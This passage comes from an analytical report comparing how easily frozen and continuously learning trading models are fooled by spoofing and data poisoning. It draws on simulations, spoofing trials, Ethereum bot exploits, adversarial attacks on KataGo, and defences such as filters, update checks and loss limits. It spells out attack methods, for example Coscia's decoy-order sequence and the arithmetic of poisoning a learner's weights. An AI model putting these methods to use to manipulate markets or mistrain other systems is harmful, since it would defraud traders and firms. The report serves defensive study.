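| 4 and -4 | 13.7, 10.4 | 21.3, 18.5 | 0, 10.8 |

With fixed strategies, the two market makers spoofed more in total than they did alone, because each could exploit the imbalance the other had created in the order book. After further learning, the first market maker spoofed much less, or not at all, and the second did most of the spoofing. Their large orders rarely offset each other, with or without the further learning.

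Cartea and colleagues describe the second outcome as coordination and say that it increases spoofing when both market makers start with no inventory. But in the corrected order, total spoofing falls in every online case they report for Cisco and Amazon. "Free-riding" might be a better description, because the first market maker benefits from the tilted book without risking a large order of its own.

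This is one of the few direct comparisons between fixed strategies and continued learning, but it covers the manipulators, not their victims. The learning was also very slow. Cartea and colleagues waited until neither strategy had changed for 100,000 steps in a row, which at one second per step is more than four trading days in an unchanging market. The other traders never adapted to the spoofing, even though the market makers spoofed in well over half of the steps in some runs.

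### Can a learner discover profitable round trips?

A learner can also manipulate prices with real trades. The reinforcement learner that Tsaknaki and colleagues tested on round trips receives only its inventory, the time and the current price as inputs. It trains on 500 round trips of 21 steps each.

The learner settled on buying gradually for 20 steps and then selling everything in one final step. At the two lower levels of volatility, this earned about 0.0005 per round trip in tests, a small but statistically significant profit. The best strategy calculated from the true model earned about five times as much. However, the paper's formula for expected profit implies that 0.0005 is close to the maximum for 20 equal purchases followed by one sale, so the learner chose nearly the best amount to buy for a strategy of that shape.

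The learner compared well with a trader who estimated the market's response from 5,000 large orders and calculated a strategy from the estimates. At the lowest volatility, that trader earned about 0.0013, more than the learner. At the middle level, the same trader earned only 0.0001 on average, and the result was statistically significant in 5 per cent of repetitions, about as often as expected by chance.

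However, the set-up helped the learner considerably. The simulation required it to end with no shares, so it had to sell whatever it had bought in the earlier steps during the last one. The reward formula also favoured buying in each step. When Tsaknaki and colleagues reversed the sign of that part of the formula, the learner sold first and bought back at the end. The learner found a suitable trade size, but much of the rest of its strategy may have come from the requirement to close the position and the form of the reward.

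Practising in a real market would be expensive too. In this model, buying the maximum of 15 shares in a single step costs 0.0675 in temporary price impact, as much as the trained learner earns in 135 round trips. A manipulator would need either a realistic simulator to practise in or a victim whose responses are much easier to see, such as Timber Hill's program.

### What the simulated markets leave out

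The profit from spoofing varies enormously between these simulations. Spoofing raised profits by 2 to 9 per cent in Wang and Wellman's market, while Byrd's learner earned up to 300 times as much as the one that could not spoof. The set-ups differ in many ways, but much of the gap probably comes from how the victims trade. Wang and Wellman's traders had chosen strategies that work well against one another, whereas Byrd's imbalance followers used a single crude rule and never abandoned it. Neither number is a useful estimate of what a spoofer could earn on a real exchange.

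Real victims are also more complicated than simulated ones. A model with hundreds of features, like those the AFM found, may respond to a false imbalance only weakly or in the opposite direction. A simulation with a single order book can't reproduce spoofing across markets. The model by Tsaknaki and colleagues has no order book, only a formula for how trades move the price.

The simulations also give the spoofer an unrealistic speed advantage. Wang and Wellman's spoofer reacts instantly, and Byrd's sends messages in 33 billionths of a second, at least 600 times faster than any of the imbalance followers. A real spoofer competes with firms that have similar equipment, and its orders sometimes execute before it can cancel them.

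The most important omission from these studies is a market in which both sides adapt. Wang and Wellman let traders change strategies against a spoofer that doesn't, while the other studies let manipulators learn to exploit traders who keep responding in the same way. If both sides learned, the market could settle into less spoofing than these studies found, or into spoofing that is harder to recognise.

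Wang suggests adjusting simulated traders until their orders resemble those of real traders. This would make the simulated markets more realistic on an ordinary day. But two simulated traders can place the same orders on an ordinary day and still respond differently to a spoof, so researchers would also need data on how real trading programs reacted to known manipulation.

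## What do court cases and known losses show?

Court records are the closest thing to public data on how real trading programs react to known manipulation. In American spoofing trials, witnesses from algorithmic trading firms testified that their programs treated the orders in the book as genuine, and some described losing money. Losses are easier to measure in cryptocurrency markets because anyone can read the transactions. But it is rarely possible to tell from either source whether the victim's model was fixed or still learning.

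### How American law defines spoofing

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 banned spoofing in US futures markets, where people trade agreements to buy or sell something at a set price on a later date. It defines spoofing as "bidding or offering with the intent to cancel the bid or offer ...". In *USA v. Michael Coscia*, Judge Ripple (2017) noted that a conviction does not require proof that the trader manipulated the market.

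The crime therefore depends on what the trader intended when placing the order. Cancelling by itself is normal. Coscia argued that high-frequency traders cancel 98 per cent of their orders, and some legal orders, such as fill-or-kill orders, are cancelled automatically unless they can trade in full immediately. Judge Ripple answered that someone who sends a fill-or-kill order wants it to trade, whereas a spoofer never wants the spoof order to trade.

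Two identical orders can thus be legal or criminal depending on the trader's intent, which traders rarely write down. Prosecutors have to infer it from trading patterns, software, chat messages and the testimony of colleagues. When two JPMorgan gold traders, Gregg Smith and Michael Nowak, stood trial, they hardly disputed that their orders looked like spoofing, but they denied intending it. The jury deliberated for a week and reported a deadlock before it convicted them, according to Kirsch's (2025) appeal judgment in *United States v. Michael Nowak*.

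Prosecutors have also charged spoofers with fraud, especially for trading before the ban. They argue that placing an order on an exchange implies that the trader wants it to execute, so placing a spoof order is a lie.

### Coscia's decoys

Michael Coscia, a commodities trader, commissioned two programs, Flash Trader and Quote Trader, and used them for about ten weeks from August 2011. He had noticed on screen that more trading took place when one side of the market was larger than the other. His programmer, Jeremiah Park, testified that Coscia wanted the programs' large orders to act "like a decoy". Park understood this to mean they should provoke a reaction from other algorithms, so the scheme targeted algorithms from the start.

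Ripple describes one round of copper trading, in price units where the smallest step is 5:

1. Coscia's program offered to sell five contracts at 32755, above the market price.
2. It posted large buy orders at 32740, then 32745, then 32750. The market rose and the five contracts sold.
3. It offered to buy five contracts at 32750, and posted sell orders for 184 contracts at 32770 and then 32765.
4. The market fell, the program bought its five contracts at 32750, and it cancelled the large orders.

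The whole round took about two-thirds of a second and earned one price step on each of five contracts. Coscia repeated the process tens of thousands of times, placing more than 450,000 large orders and making $1.4 million, or about $3 per large order.

The last buy order in step 2 must have been at the best buying price, because anyone bidding 32755 would have traded with Coscia's own sell order. So at least one successful spoofer posted at the best price, where Fabre and Challet's method would rarely detect him.

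Coscia could take that risk because his program withdrew the large orders after a few milliseconds, when any of them partly executed, or when the small order traded. On the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME), 35.6 per cent of his small orders executed, compared with only 0.08 per cent of his large ones. With a success rate of 35.6 per cent, the spoofer in the earlier invented example could have tolerated a fill risk of 1.4 per cent.

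The same rules helped to convict him. A trader who really wants fifty contracts has no obvious reason to cancel the other forty because ten have traded. When asked why only the large orders had this protection, Coscia said that was "just how it was programmed". The jury convicted him on all counts, the judge sentenced him to three years in prison, and the appeal court upheld both decisions. Prosecutors would find it harder to make such a case about a program like Byrd's reinforcement learner, which learned to spoof without anyone writing a rule for it.

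Witnesses from the trading firms Citadel, Teza Technologies and XTX Markets described losing money by trading with Coscia. Ripple's account of their testimony doesn't cover how the firms' models worked. The scheme was profitable for ten weeks, which suggests that any learning by its victims was too slow or too diluted to stop it.

It's also unclear whether learning would have helped. In the copper example, a program that forecast prices a tenth of a second ahead might have recorded that prices rose after large buy orders, because other programs reacted to them, and learned to give such orders more weight. After a full second the rise would have disappeared, so a program that forecast that far ahead might have learned to give them less weight.

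### Gold traders and the algorithms they triggered

James Vorley and Cedric Chanu manually traded gold and other precious metals for Deutsche Bank. They usually placed their genuine order as an "iceberg", which shows other traders only part of its size, and posted large visible orders on the other side. A jury convicted Vorley on three counts of wire fraud and Chanu on seven, but acquitted them of conspiracy and the remaining counts. Judge Tharp's 2021 trial-court opinion and Judge Flaum's 2022 appeal judgment, both in *Appendix* (2022), describe the evidence in detail.

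On 12 February 2010, Vorley still needed four of the fifteen gold contracts he wanted to buy. He posted eleven sell orders for ten contracts each, worth about $12 million in total. These orders made up 58.8 per cent of the visible book. The midprice fell from about $1,088.45 to $1,088.30, and he got his four contracts. A standard gold contract covers 100 ounces, so the 15-cent fall was worth $60 to him on four contracts.

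The traders knew that programs were reacting to their orders. When a colleague asked Chanu whether he was "flashing bids" to help complete a sale, Chanu replied that it was just to trigger the algorithm. Kirsch recounts that Christopher Jordan, a former JPMorgan trader convicted in a separate trial, told the FBI he had spoofed partly "to outperform the algorithms".

Two witnesses explained how those algorithms used the orders. Anand Twells of Citadel, who had also testified against Coscia, said his firm's strategies treated orders in the book as genuine signs of supply and demand, and constantly recalculated a fair value from them. Travis Varner of Quantlab Financial said the first five price levels mattered to his firm's valuation, and larger orders could influence its decisions more. He said its algorithms would have difficulty trading successfully if orders did not reflect true supply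 and demand.

Like the toy model, these programs had no input for whether a trader meant an order. The defence argued that the traders' intent therefore could not have mattered to the algorithms. One defence lawyer told the jury that "it is not fraud when a supercomputer makes a bad bet and guesses wrong", Law360 reported. Tharp rejected the argument because the firms had programmed their algorithms on the understanding that every order was genuine.

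The testimony is not very specific, though. The defence pointed out that neither witness had said his firm was trading on six of the seven days for which the jury convicted Chanu, and the same was true of two of Vorley's three counts. Tharp considered this irrelevant because prosecutors had to prove only that the false orders were capable of influencing trading decisions.

The best evidence of an actual reaction comes from 61 trading episodes analysed by Kumar Venkataraman, a finance professor who testified for the prosecution. Before the spoofing, the order book held an average of 45 contracts on the side where the false orders would appear and 42 on the other. Afterwards it held 168 and 41, so the imbalance towards the false side rose from 0.03 to 0.61. The genuine orders filled about ten times faster while the false orders were in the book.

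Prosecutors had selected these episodes, and the defence accused them of cherry-picking. Successful spoofs would naturally make better exhibits than failed ones, so ten times is probably too high as an estimate for all the traders' attempts. The broader data, from August 2009 to July 2013, show that the pattern itself was routine. This table gives the figures for genuine iceberg orders and for groups of ten-contract orders on the opposite side:

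| Trader | Groups of opposite orders | Icebergs filled | Opposite orders filled | Median life of icebergs | Median life of opposite orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vorley | 1,616 | 60% | 1.8% | 52 seconds | 1.3 seconds |
| Chanu | 1,191 | 57.9% | 0.4% | 75 seconds | 3.0 seconds |

David Liew, a colleague who pleaded guilty and testified against them, explained how they chose prices. Orders too far from the market looked fake and had no effect, while orders too close might execute. He also thought several small orders placed one after another looked more natural than a single large one. He said a spoofer might risk $50,000 to try to make $5,000.

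In a set of 100 episodes at JPMorgan, 0.18 per cent of the contracts in Smith's false orders traded, compared with 79 per cent in his genuine ones. Nowak's figures were 0.22 and 90 per cent. A former colleague recalled Smith explaining that "size moves the market", and another saw him throw his glasses at the screen when a false order executed. The appeal court upheld the convictions of Smith, Nowak and Jordan in August 2025.

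### Why didn't the algorithms stop falling for it?

The charges against Vorley and Chanu covered about five years of trading. If firms such as Citadel and Quantlab had been training their models to discount sudden large orders, the false orders should gradually have lost their effect. Venkataraman's averages combine episodes from different years, so they can't show whether this happened. Tharp, however, considered it reasonable to infer that Vorley and Chanu kept spoofing because it was profitable.

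A model could have kept learning throughout and still changed little. In those four years, Vorley and Chanu together placed about 33,000 ten-contract orders opposite their icebergs, or roughly 33 per trading day. A model trained on all the orders in the market would have seen so many genuine ones that these 33,000 would barely have affected its weights. This dilution makes a model expensive to poison, but it also slows the model in learning to recognize spoofing.

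Twells and Varner described their models' inputs, but neither description shows how often the firms refitted them. A frozen model, a model retrained nightly and an online learner could all have calculated a fair value from the top of the book in the way they described.

### Crypto bots that took the bait

Automated traders on Ethereum, a public blockchain, are easier to study. Ethereum records transactions in blocks, and pending transactions are often public. Some bots search these pending transactions for large purchases. When a bot finds one, it buys the same token first and sells after the large purchase has pushed up the price, a tactic traders call a sandwich.

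In April 2023, two brothers, Anton and James Peraire-Bueno, turned this habit against the bots. *US court acquits brothers in alleged $25 million Ethereum fraud case* (2026), in which UA.News relays a CoinDesk report, and the law firm Steptoe's *SDNY Crypto-Fraud Acquittal Highlights Limits Of Wire Fraud Statute* (2026) describe the scheme:

1. The brothers published eight bait transactions, which looked like profitable targets for a sandwich. The bots prepared purchases to go ahead of them.
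2. The brothers ran validators, computers that take turns adding blocks to Ethereum. When one of theirs had its turn, an intermediary called a relay offered it a block containing the bots' supposedly private orders.
3. The validator signed an invalid version of the block's header. The relay failed to check two fields in it and revealed the contents of the block.
4. The brothers then built their own block. They kept the bots' purchases, but replaced the bait with sales of the tokens that the bots had just bought.

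The bots paid about $25 million for tokens they could hardly resell. The brothers' validator incurred a penalty of about one ether, Ethereum's currency.

The bait was an input attack because it made the bots forecast a profit from a purchase that would not happen as expected. The brothers also needed a software flaw to rearrange the block. The defence's *Defendants' Memorandum of Law in Support of Joint Motions to Dismiss* (2024) calls the bots "programmed" to make sandwich trades. That suggests a fixed strategy, though its parameters may have changed. Even an online learner would have had no time to adapt, because the brothers took the money in 12 seconds.

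Prosecutors charged the brothers in May 2024 with wire fraud and several kinds of conspiracy. The jury could not agree on a verdict in November 2025. On 16 November 2026, Judge Jessica Clarke acquitted both men, ruling that prosecutors had not proved a material misrepresentation, which wire fraud requires. Publishing a transaction was not a promise that it would appear in a particular place in a block. The bait transactions did execute, less than a minute later.

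Steptoe explains that Clarke distinguished the case from spoofing. Regulated exchanges have rules against orders the trader intends to cancel, so placing one can convey a false message. No comparable terms bound the brothers on Ethereum. According to Protos' *Code is Law*, her ruling covers only whether the evidence supported the charges, not whether the conduct was "right or moral". Before the acquittal, DL News' *Court dispatch* reported that the bots' owners had testified they would not have let their programs make the trades if they had known what would follow.

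Clarke relied partly on the case of Avraham Eisenberg, who manipulated the crypto platform Mango Markets in 2022 and withdrew more than $100 million. The platform's software let him borrow against almost worthless collateral. Another judge overturned Eisenberg's wire-fraud conviction in 2025 because prosecutors had not shown a false statement. DL News reported that prosecutors had appealed, so a higher court may take a different view of deceiving software that has no terms of use.

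A slower attack hit a sandwich bot called JaredFromSubway.eth in June 2026. According to Protos' *MEV bot JaredFromSubway.eth loses $7.5M to approvals honeypot*, the attacker created fake tokens and let the bot make small, real profits from trading them over 97 blocks. While trading, the bot also gave the attacker's programs permission to spend its real funds. It never withdrew the permissions, and in a final transaction the attacker used them to take $7.5 million.

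This resembles poisoning in its timing, because the attacker paid for a series of harmless-looking trades, made a lasting change to the victim and collected the profit later. But the change was to the bot's spending permissions, not to a model's parameters, so a bot with frozen parameters could have made the same mistake.

### What the victims lost and how they responded

These are the losses for which the sources give a figure:

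| Victim | Year | Known loss |
|---|---|---|
| Citadel, trading with Coscia | 2011 | $480 in 0.4 seconds |
| Teza, trading with Coscia | 2011 | $10,000 in an hour |
| XTX, trading with Coscia | 2011 | "Probably" low hundreds of thousands of dollars |
| Mango Markets | 2022 | More than $100 million |
| Owners of the Ethereum bots | 2023 | About $25 million |
| JaredFromSubway.eth | 2026 | $7.5 million |

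The crypto losses are much larger mainly because the attackers could take whatever the programs were able to spend or lend, while a spoofer on a traditional exchange gets only a slightly better price on each trade. The table therefore doesn't show that crypto bots are worse at forecasting than programs on those exchanges.

The three firms' losses also don't account for all of Coscia's $1.4 million gain. If XTX lost $300,000, for instance, more than $1 million came from traders who aren't in the table. Total losses may have exceeded his gain, since victims of spoofing also trade at bad prices with people other than the spoofer, as they did in Byrd's simulation.

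Fines don't show how much victims lost. JPMorgan paid more than $920 million to settle its case, according to the US Justice Department, but that sum combines a penalty, surrendered profits and compensation, and the case also covered Treasury notes and bonds. Prosecutors in fraud trials don't have to prove how much anyone lost. Kirsch cites a 2025 Supreme Court ruling that wire fraud doesn't require economic loss, although judges do consider estimated losses at sentencing.

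Tharp notes that some traders in the Coscia case testified that his orders had driven them out of the market. Varner said that Quantlab would not want to trade on the CME at all if orders there routinely misrepresented traders' intentions. The CME began investigating Smith after a market participant complained. The developer of the flawed Ethereum software released a fix within 24 hours of the Peraire-Buenos' trades. The operator of JaredFromSubway.eth wrote "Well played" to the attacker, asked the attacker to return about half of the money within 48 hours and threatened legal action otherwise.

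All of these responses came from people, not from a model that detected the manipulation and corrected its own parameters. Timber Hill, too, eventually stopped its program from adjusting prices in the exploitable way. Firms may well have retrained their models after being spoofed, but they have good reason to keep this private, because the details would help competitors and future manipulators.

### Cases that never reach a court

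Court records include only manipulators who were caught, and the convicted spoofers were unusually easy to spot. Coscia's average order was about 16 times the size of his average trade, while the ratio for other traders ranged from 0.9 to 2.6. Only 0.57 per cent of his large orders stayed in the market for more than a second, compared with 65 per cent of those from other high-frequency traders. A spoofer who placed orders of ordinary size and let more of them execute would be much harder to find, but might also move prices less.

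The spoofing trials also concern old markets and models. Coscia ran his scheme in 2011, and the charges against Vorley and Chanu covered trading up to 2013. At that time, the CME's trading system showed only the ten best prices on each side of the book. Firms have had years to change their models since, so these convictions are poor evidence of how easily a spoofer could fool a program in 2026.

Poisoning with real trades would be especially unlikely to appear in a spoofing case. Someone who buys shares to teach a model a false pattern wants those orders to execute, so the purchases fall outside the Dodd-Frank definition of spoofing. Prosecutors would need another charge, such as price manipulation or fraud, and would have to explain to a jury why a genuine purchase was deceptive. They would probably also need the victim's records to prove that its model had changed. The absence of convictions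 for poisoning is therefore weak evidence that nobody has tried it.

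## Are frozen models meaningfully harder to exploit?

Freezing a model's parameters prevents poisoning but not spoofing, which is the only one of the two attacks that has come before courts. An attacker also has longer to study a frozen model, which repeats the same mistake until somebody intervenes. Whether freezing helps overall depends on which attack is more likely and how soon the firm notices its losses.

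| Model | Exposure to input attacks | Exposure to poisoning | Time available to study the model | Recovery after an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | Full, and the same spoof keeps working | None | Until the firm replaces it | Immediate, but the weakness remains |
| Periodically retrained | Full between refits | Low per false observation, with a delay | Until the next refit, or longer if the new version has the same weakness | Corrupted weights last until a refit on cleaner data |
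| Online learner | Full at first, lower if spoofs fail in quick succession | High | Short, and each test changes the model | Gradual, as honest data arrive |
| Online learner with checked updates | Full until a corrected version passes the check | Moderate, because small changes can pass | Until the next approved update | Quick if the firm restores an earlier version |

In the last row, the learner calculates new weights continuously, but the program trades on them only after they pass a test. The entries are judgements based on how each kind of model works. No published experiment appears to attack both a frozen and an updating version of the same trading model. In Ataiefard and Hemmati's simulated market, for instance, the target models had all finished learning before the attacker began.

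### What a learner gains from failed spoofs

The toy learner from the discussion of poisoning forecasts a price move of wI ticks, where I is the imbalance and w starts at 2. A spoof that raises I from 0 to 0.8 shifts the forecast by 1.6 ticks. If the price then doesn't move, the learner's revision is

new w = w + 0.1 × (0 - 0.8w) × 0.8 = 0.936w.

The next spoof shifts the forecast by 1.50 ticks, the one after that by 1.40 and the eleventh by only 0.83. With nothing else happening in between, a hundred spoofs shift it by a total of

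1.6 × (1 - 0.936^100) / (1 - 0.936) = 25 ticks.

The same hundred spoofs shift a frozen model's forecasts by a total of 160 ticks. If the victim raises its buying price by the full shift after each spoof and the spoofer then sells it 100 shares, the spoofer gains a total of €160 from the frozen model and €25 from the model that keeps learning.

However, a spoofer can wait between attempts. Honest data pull w back towards 2, and under the earlier assumptions each honest observation closes 1 per cent of the gap on average. This is what a hundred failed spoofs then achieve:

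| Honest observations between spoofs | Total shift in the learner's forecast |
|---|---|
| 0 | 25 ticks |
| 10 | 104 ticks |
| 100 | 154 ticks |

If the learner updates every second, someone who spoofs every hundred seconds loses less than 4 per cent of the effect and can still spoof about 300 times a day. The Deutsche Bank traders Vorley and Chanu together averaged fewer than three groups of opposite orders a day, so each group's effect on this learner would have worn off long before the next.

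The calculation also assumes that the spoofs don't affect the price. If other programs push the price up by 0.8 ticks before the learner records the outcome, w falls towards 1 instead of 0. If they push it up by 1.6 ticks, w doesn't fall, and an attacker who pays for a larger move can raise w, as described earlier.

Learning to discount spoofs can also make a learner underreact to honest orders. The toy learner uses one weight for every imbalance, so ten failed spoofs in a row cut its response to honest orders too, from 2 to 1.03. When a genuine imbalance of 0.8 next appears, the price will rise by 1.6 ticks on average, but the learner will predict a rise of only 0.83. If the learner is a market maker, it will sell for about 0.8 cents per share too little. An attacker could cause this on purpose, and it would cost less than teaching the learner to overreact, because the attacker takes some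 fill risk but doesn't have to move the price.

A model with more inputs could limit this damage. Let J be the imbalance among orders that have been in the book for at least a second and K the imbalance among newer ones, and let the forecast be

r = uJ + vK.

A spoof that lasts half a second changes only K, so when it fails, the learner reduces v and leaves u unchanged. This teaches it to discount brief orders without anyone defining a spoof, which a frozen model can't do. The spoofer's obvious response is to leave the orders in the book longer and accept a higher risk that they fill.

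### How long does an attacker have to study the model?

Suppose an attacker wants to estimate the toy model's weight w to within 0.1 by repeatedly posting the same spoof and watching how far the victim moves its quotes. If other influences typically move the quotes by a tick, an estimate from one attempt has a standard error of about 1 / 0.8 = 1.25. Averaging over n attempts divides this by the square root of n. For two standard errors to equal 0.1, the standard error must fall to 0.05, which takes 625 attempts. At one attempt a minute, that is more than ten hours of trading.

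An attacker can spread attempts to exploit a frozen model over several days. Refitting the model every night forces the attacker to start again each morning only if the new weights differ noticeably from the old ones. An online learner is harder to measure because every failed attempt changes its weights.

New parameters don't necessarily remove an old weakness, though. Nehemya and colleagues trained three neural networks on share prices up to 1 January 2018 and then fixed their parameters. They calculated a small price distortion from the next three trading days and applied it to data from the following six weeks. It fooled the models throughout, though its effect gradually declined. The exception was the week of 2 to 8 February, when the market fell sharply and the distortion was least effective.

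During testing, the models predicted the direction of undistorted prices correctly 66 to 68 per cent of the time, about as often as in training. A firm that retrained only when accuracy fell might therefore have left its model unchanged while the same attack kept working. A distortion calculated for one network also fooled the other two in 93 to 95 per cent of cases for IBM and Apple, probably because all three processed prices in the same way before making a forecast. A firm that refits its model but keeps the same inputs may therefore preserve the weakness. However, this attacker altered the price feed directly, so an attack that used orders might stop working sooner.

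### Fixed parameters in the game of Go

The best evidence on attacking fixed programs comes from Go, a board game in which players capture each other's stones by surrounding them. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo's parameters stayed fixed, and the attacking program could run KataGo's network on any position to see how it would respond.

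The attacker first learned to make KataGo end the game early and lose. This trick worked in 99.9 per cent of games when KataGo chose its moves without searching ahead, and learning it took 0.13 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo. The researchers then blocked the trick with a hand-written rule and trained the attacker again. This time it learned to lure KataGo into forming a ring of stones and leaving the ring unprotected. It won more than 97 per cent of games against KataGo playing at superhuman strength, after training with less than 14 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo.

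The attacker loses to amateur Go players. It beats its target by exploiting specific mistakes, much as the Oslo traders did with Timber Hill's program. The method also worked against other Go programs, and human experts could copy it.

KataGo's developer responded by including positions from the attack in its training. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested whether this solved the problem. The retrained versions defended well against the original attacker, but new ones could still beat them:

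| KataGo version | Search steps per move | Win rate of an attacker trained against it |
|---|---|---|
| 2022, before the defence | 4,096 | 97% |
| May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |

This resembles a trading firm refitting its model after each known attack. Retraining made the victim harder to beat, but every new version still had some form of the same weakness.

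Tseng and colleagues also ran nine rounds in which an attacker and a defender took turns to learn. The final defender beat the attackers from all earlier rounds, but the last attacker still won 42 per cent of games against it at 65,536 search steps, after using 26 per cent as much computing power as the defender. Another new attacker used less than 5 per cent as much computing power as the defender and won 81 per cent of games at 512 search steps, but only 4 per cent at 4,096. A defender built on a different type of neural network lost 78 per cent of its games to a newly adapted attacker.

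Defending against any one fixed attack took little computation. In the nine-round experiment, training the attackers took 18 times as much computation as training the defenders. This is encouraging for a firm that can respond faster than its opponents can find new attacks. Tseng and colleagues suggest defences that update the victim while attackers are still learning to exploit it, but they didn't test any. The Go results show that fixed programs are vulnerable and that occasional retraining is not enough, but not that continuous learning would do better.

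The Go results probably also overstate how easily an outsider could find such a weakness in a trading model. A Go attacker can practise against an exact copy of the victim without risking money, but a trader usually has no copy, risks having every test order filled, and sees the model's response mixed with everyone else's orders.

### Filtering the data or limiting each update

An online learner could filter suspicious-looking observations out of its training data. *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning* (Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri, 2019) compared several such filters on classifiers that updated after every example. None of the data came from trading. The tasks included diagnosing breast cancer, telling bags from sandals and judging whether film reviews were positive.

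One filter rejects any example whose inputs are too large. Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri proved that this is a weak defence, because the number of false examples an attacker needs grows only with the logarithm of the required precision. Each halving of the remaining distance to the attacker's target therefore takes roughly the same number of extra examples. The filter would give the toy learner no extra protection, because its input already lies between -1 and 1.

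A stronger filter, called Slab, uses data that the attacker could not have touched. For a model that predicts rises and falls, it works like this:

1. Calculate the average inputs before a rise and the average inputs before a fall.
2. Draw a line through these two averages.
3. When a new observation arrives, measure its distance along that line from the average for its own outcome.
4. Reject the observation if the distance exceeds a threshold.

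Slab performed best overall. When attackers supplied a tenth of the data, the learners usually made the fewest errors if the filter's threshold discarded 10 or 30 per cent of the honest examples. Stricter filters slowed learning too much, and looser ones let in too much false data.

These filters may be poorly suited to trading. The breast cancer task was easy, with nine inputs, and honest examples quickly undid the poisoning. On the film reviews, with 100 inputs, attackers could cause more errors than the number of false examples they supplied. The models the AFM studied had hundreds or thousands of inputs, and short-term prices are hard to predict. A trading firm would also struggle to find order book data that it knew to be free of manipulation.

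The filter can also stop a learner from discovering that large imbalances sometimes mean nothing, while still letting it be poisoned. Suppose the average imbalance is 0.2 before a rise and -0.2 before a fall, and the filter rejects any observation more than 0.8 from the average for its outcome. If a poisoner creates an imbalance of 0.8 and then pushes the price up, the observation is 0.6 from the average for rises, so the filter accepts it. If a spoof creates the same imbalance before a fall, the observation is 1.0 from the average for falls, so the filter rejects it.

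A firm could instead limit how much each observation changes the weight. If the toy learner's weight can move by at most 0.02 at a time, ten of the attacker's pushes raise it from 2 to 2.2 instead of 3.45. But the learner also learns more slowly from failed spoofs, so a hundred in a row shift its forecast by 81 ticks in total instead of 25. The limit makes the learner more like a frozen model, which is harder to mistrain but keeps reacting to repeated spoofs.

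### Testing new parameters before using them

Delaying an update allows time for genuine data to outweigh false data, and for the firm to compare the new weights with the old ones on held-out data. How long this comparison takes depends on how large the corruption is.

Suppose the correct weight is 2, an attacker has raised the new one to 2.3, and influences other than the imbalance typically move the price by a tick. Using 2.3 adds 0.3² × 0.1 = 0.009 to the average squared error, which would be 1 with the correct weight. To detect such a small difference at two standard errors, the firm needs about

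16 / (0.3² × 0.1) = 1,800 honest observations,

or half an hour of data at one per second. If the attacker raises the weight by only 0.05, the firm needs 64,000 observations, more than two trading days. An attacker who knows about the test can therefore make small changes and repeat them.

One remedy is to compare each candidate with the last version a person approved, not with yesterday's weights. An attacker who adds 0.05 a day would pass a half-hour test against yesterday's version every time, but the gap from the approved version reaches 0.3 after six days, and half an hour of honest data is enough to reveal it.

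A frozen model becomes less accurate if the market changes before the next refit. If the correct weight drops from 2 to 1, the toy online learner closes half the gap in 69 seconds. A model refitted at night uses the wrong weight for the rest of the day, which adds 1² × 0.1 = 0.1 to its average squared error.

But fast learning also reduces accuracy when the market hasn't changed. With a step size of 0.1, random price moves alone keep the online learner's weight about 0.22 away from its correct value, which adds about 0.005 to the average squared error. A nightly model whose weight is exactly right on nineteen days and off by 1 on the twentieth has the same average error. If the market changes less than that, the nightly model forecasts better even without an attacker. The online learner's random errors also hide manipulation, because the attacker's first push raises the weight by only 0.19,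 which is less than its usual error.

Public evidence doesn't settle how quickly real trading models go out of date. The networks trained by Nehemya and colleagues, which predicted prices five minutes ahead, stayed accurate for six weeks without an update. But the firms in the AFM's 2023 study worked over much shorter horizons and regularly changed their models' weights, which suggests that they found the updates worthwhile.

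A firm can also retrain a model on examples of an attack, but this makes the model less accurate on ordinary data. When Nehemya and colleagues did this, with distorted prices making up 40 per cent of the retraining data, the distortion produced the attacker's chosen forecast about 70 per cent of the time, down from more than 90. Accuracy on undistorted prices fell from almost 70 per cent to just under 60. Guessing would score 50 per cent on both measures, so retraining removed about half of the attacker's advantage over guessing, but also about half of the model's. The test favoured the firm by assuming it knew the exact distortion in advance.

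### Giving less weight to orders that traders can cancel

Spoofing would be harder if models ignored new orders until they had been in the book for some time. The court records suggest that a model that waited one second would have ignored almost all of Michael Coscia's large orders. It would also have ignored about a third of the large orders from other high-frequency traders and counted the rest a second late, which is a long delay for firms that forecast over extremely short horizons.

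The same rule would have done much less against Vorley and Chanu, because more than half of their opposite orders lasted longer than a second. Spoofers could also adapt to any known waiting time by leaving their orders in the book slightly longer, but the added risk of being filled would still make spoofing more expensive.

A firm could also discount orders far from the best price. But that would discard useful information and stop only some spoofers, since others, like Coscia, post at the best price.

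Training a model to recognise spoof orders would be more selective, but it requires examples. According to Fabre and Challet, attempts to predict manipulation often rely on prosecuted cases, which mostly involve spoofers who were easy to spot.

Trades are harder to fake than orders because they cost money and nobody can cancel them afterwards. But a model that relied only on trades would lose the information in the order book, and it could still be exploited, since Timber Hill's losses came from real trades. An exchange can make spoofing riskier by hiding part of the order book. This affects frozen and learning models alike.

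### Limits on losses and orders

A firm can stop a program once it has lost a certain amount, which limits the damage even if the firm doesn't know how the attack works. This protects every kind of model, including one that an attacker has already poisoned.

A loss limit is hard to set. Suppose a program earns €1,000 on an average day with a standard deviation of €2,000, and the firm stops it after a loss of €3,000. If profits follow a normal distribution, the program would end about six days a year below that limit even without manipulation. The spoof in the earlier example cost its victim only €3 each time, so an attacker could repeat it hundreds of times a day without triggering the limit. A second limit on how fast the program loses money might catch a rapid spoofer like Coscia, but a rival could also trigger either limit deliberately to remove a competitor from the market.

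EU rules already require automatic limits on orders. ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) lists limits on price, order value, order volume, the number of messages and the repeated execution of a strategy. Firms must block orders that exceed these limits, and ESMA expects them to prevent traders from overriding the blocks on their own.

These blocks are meant to stop erroneous orders, but an order triggered by a spoof usually looks normal. In the earlier example, the toy program bought 300 shares at 100.01, a price and quantity that no sensible limit would reject. A limit on repeated execution comes closest to a defence, and might have slowed Timber Hill's program, which kept trading with the same result.

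### Training a market maker against an adversary

A firm can prepare a trading program for attacks by training it in a simulated market that a second program makes as difficult as possible. *Robust Market Making via Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Spooner and Savani, 2020) develops this idea for market makers. The market maker chooses its buying and selling prices, and the adversary chooses conditions, such as the direction of price drift, to reduce the market maker's profit.

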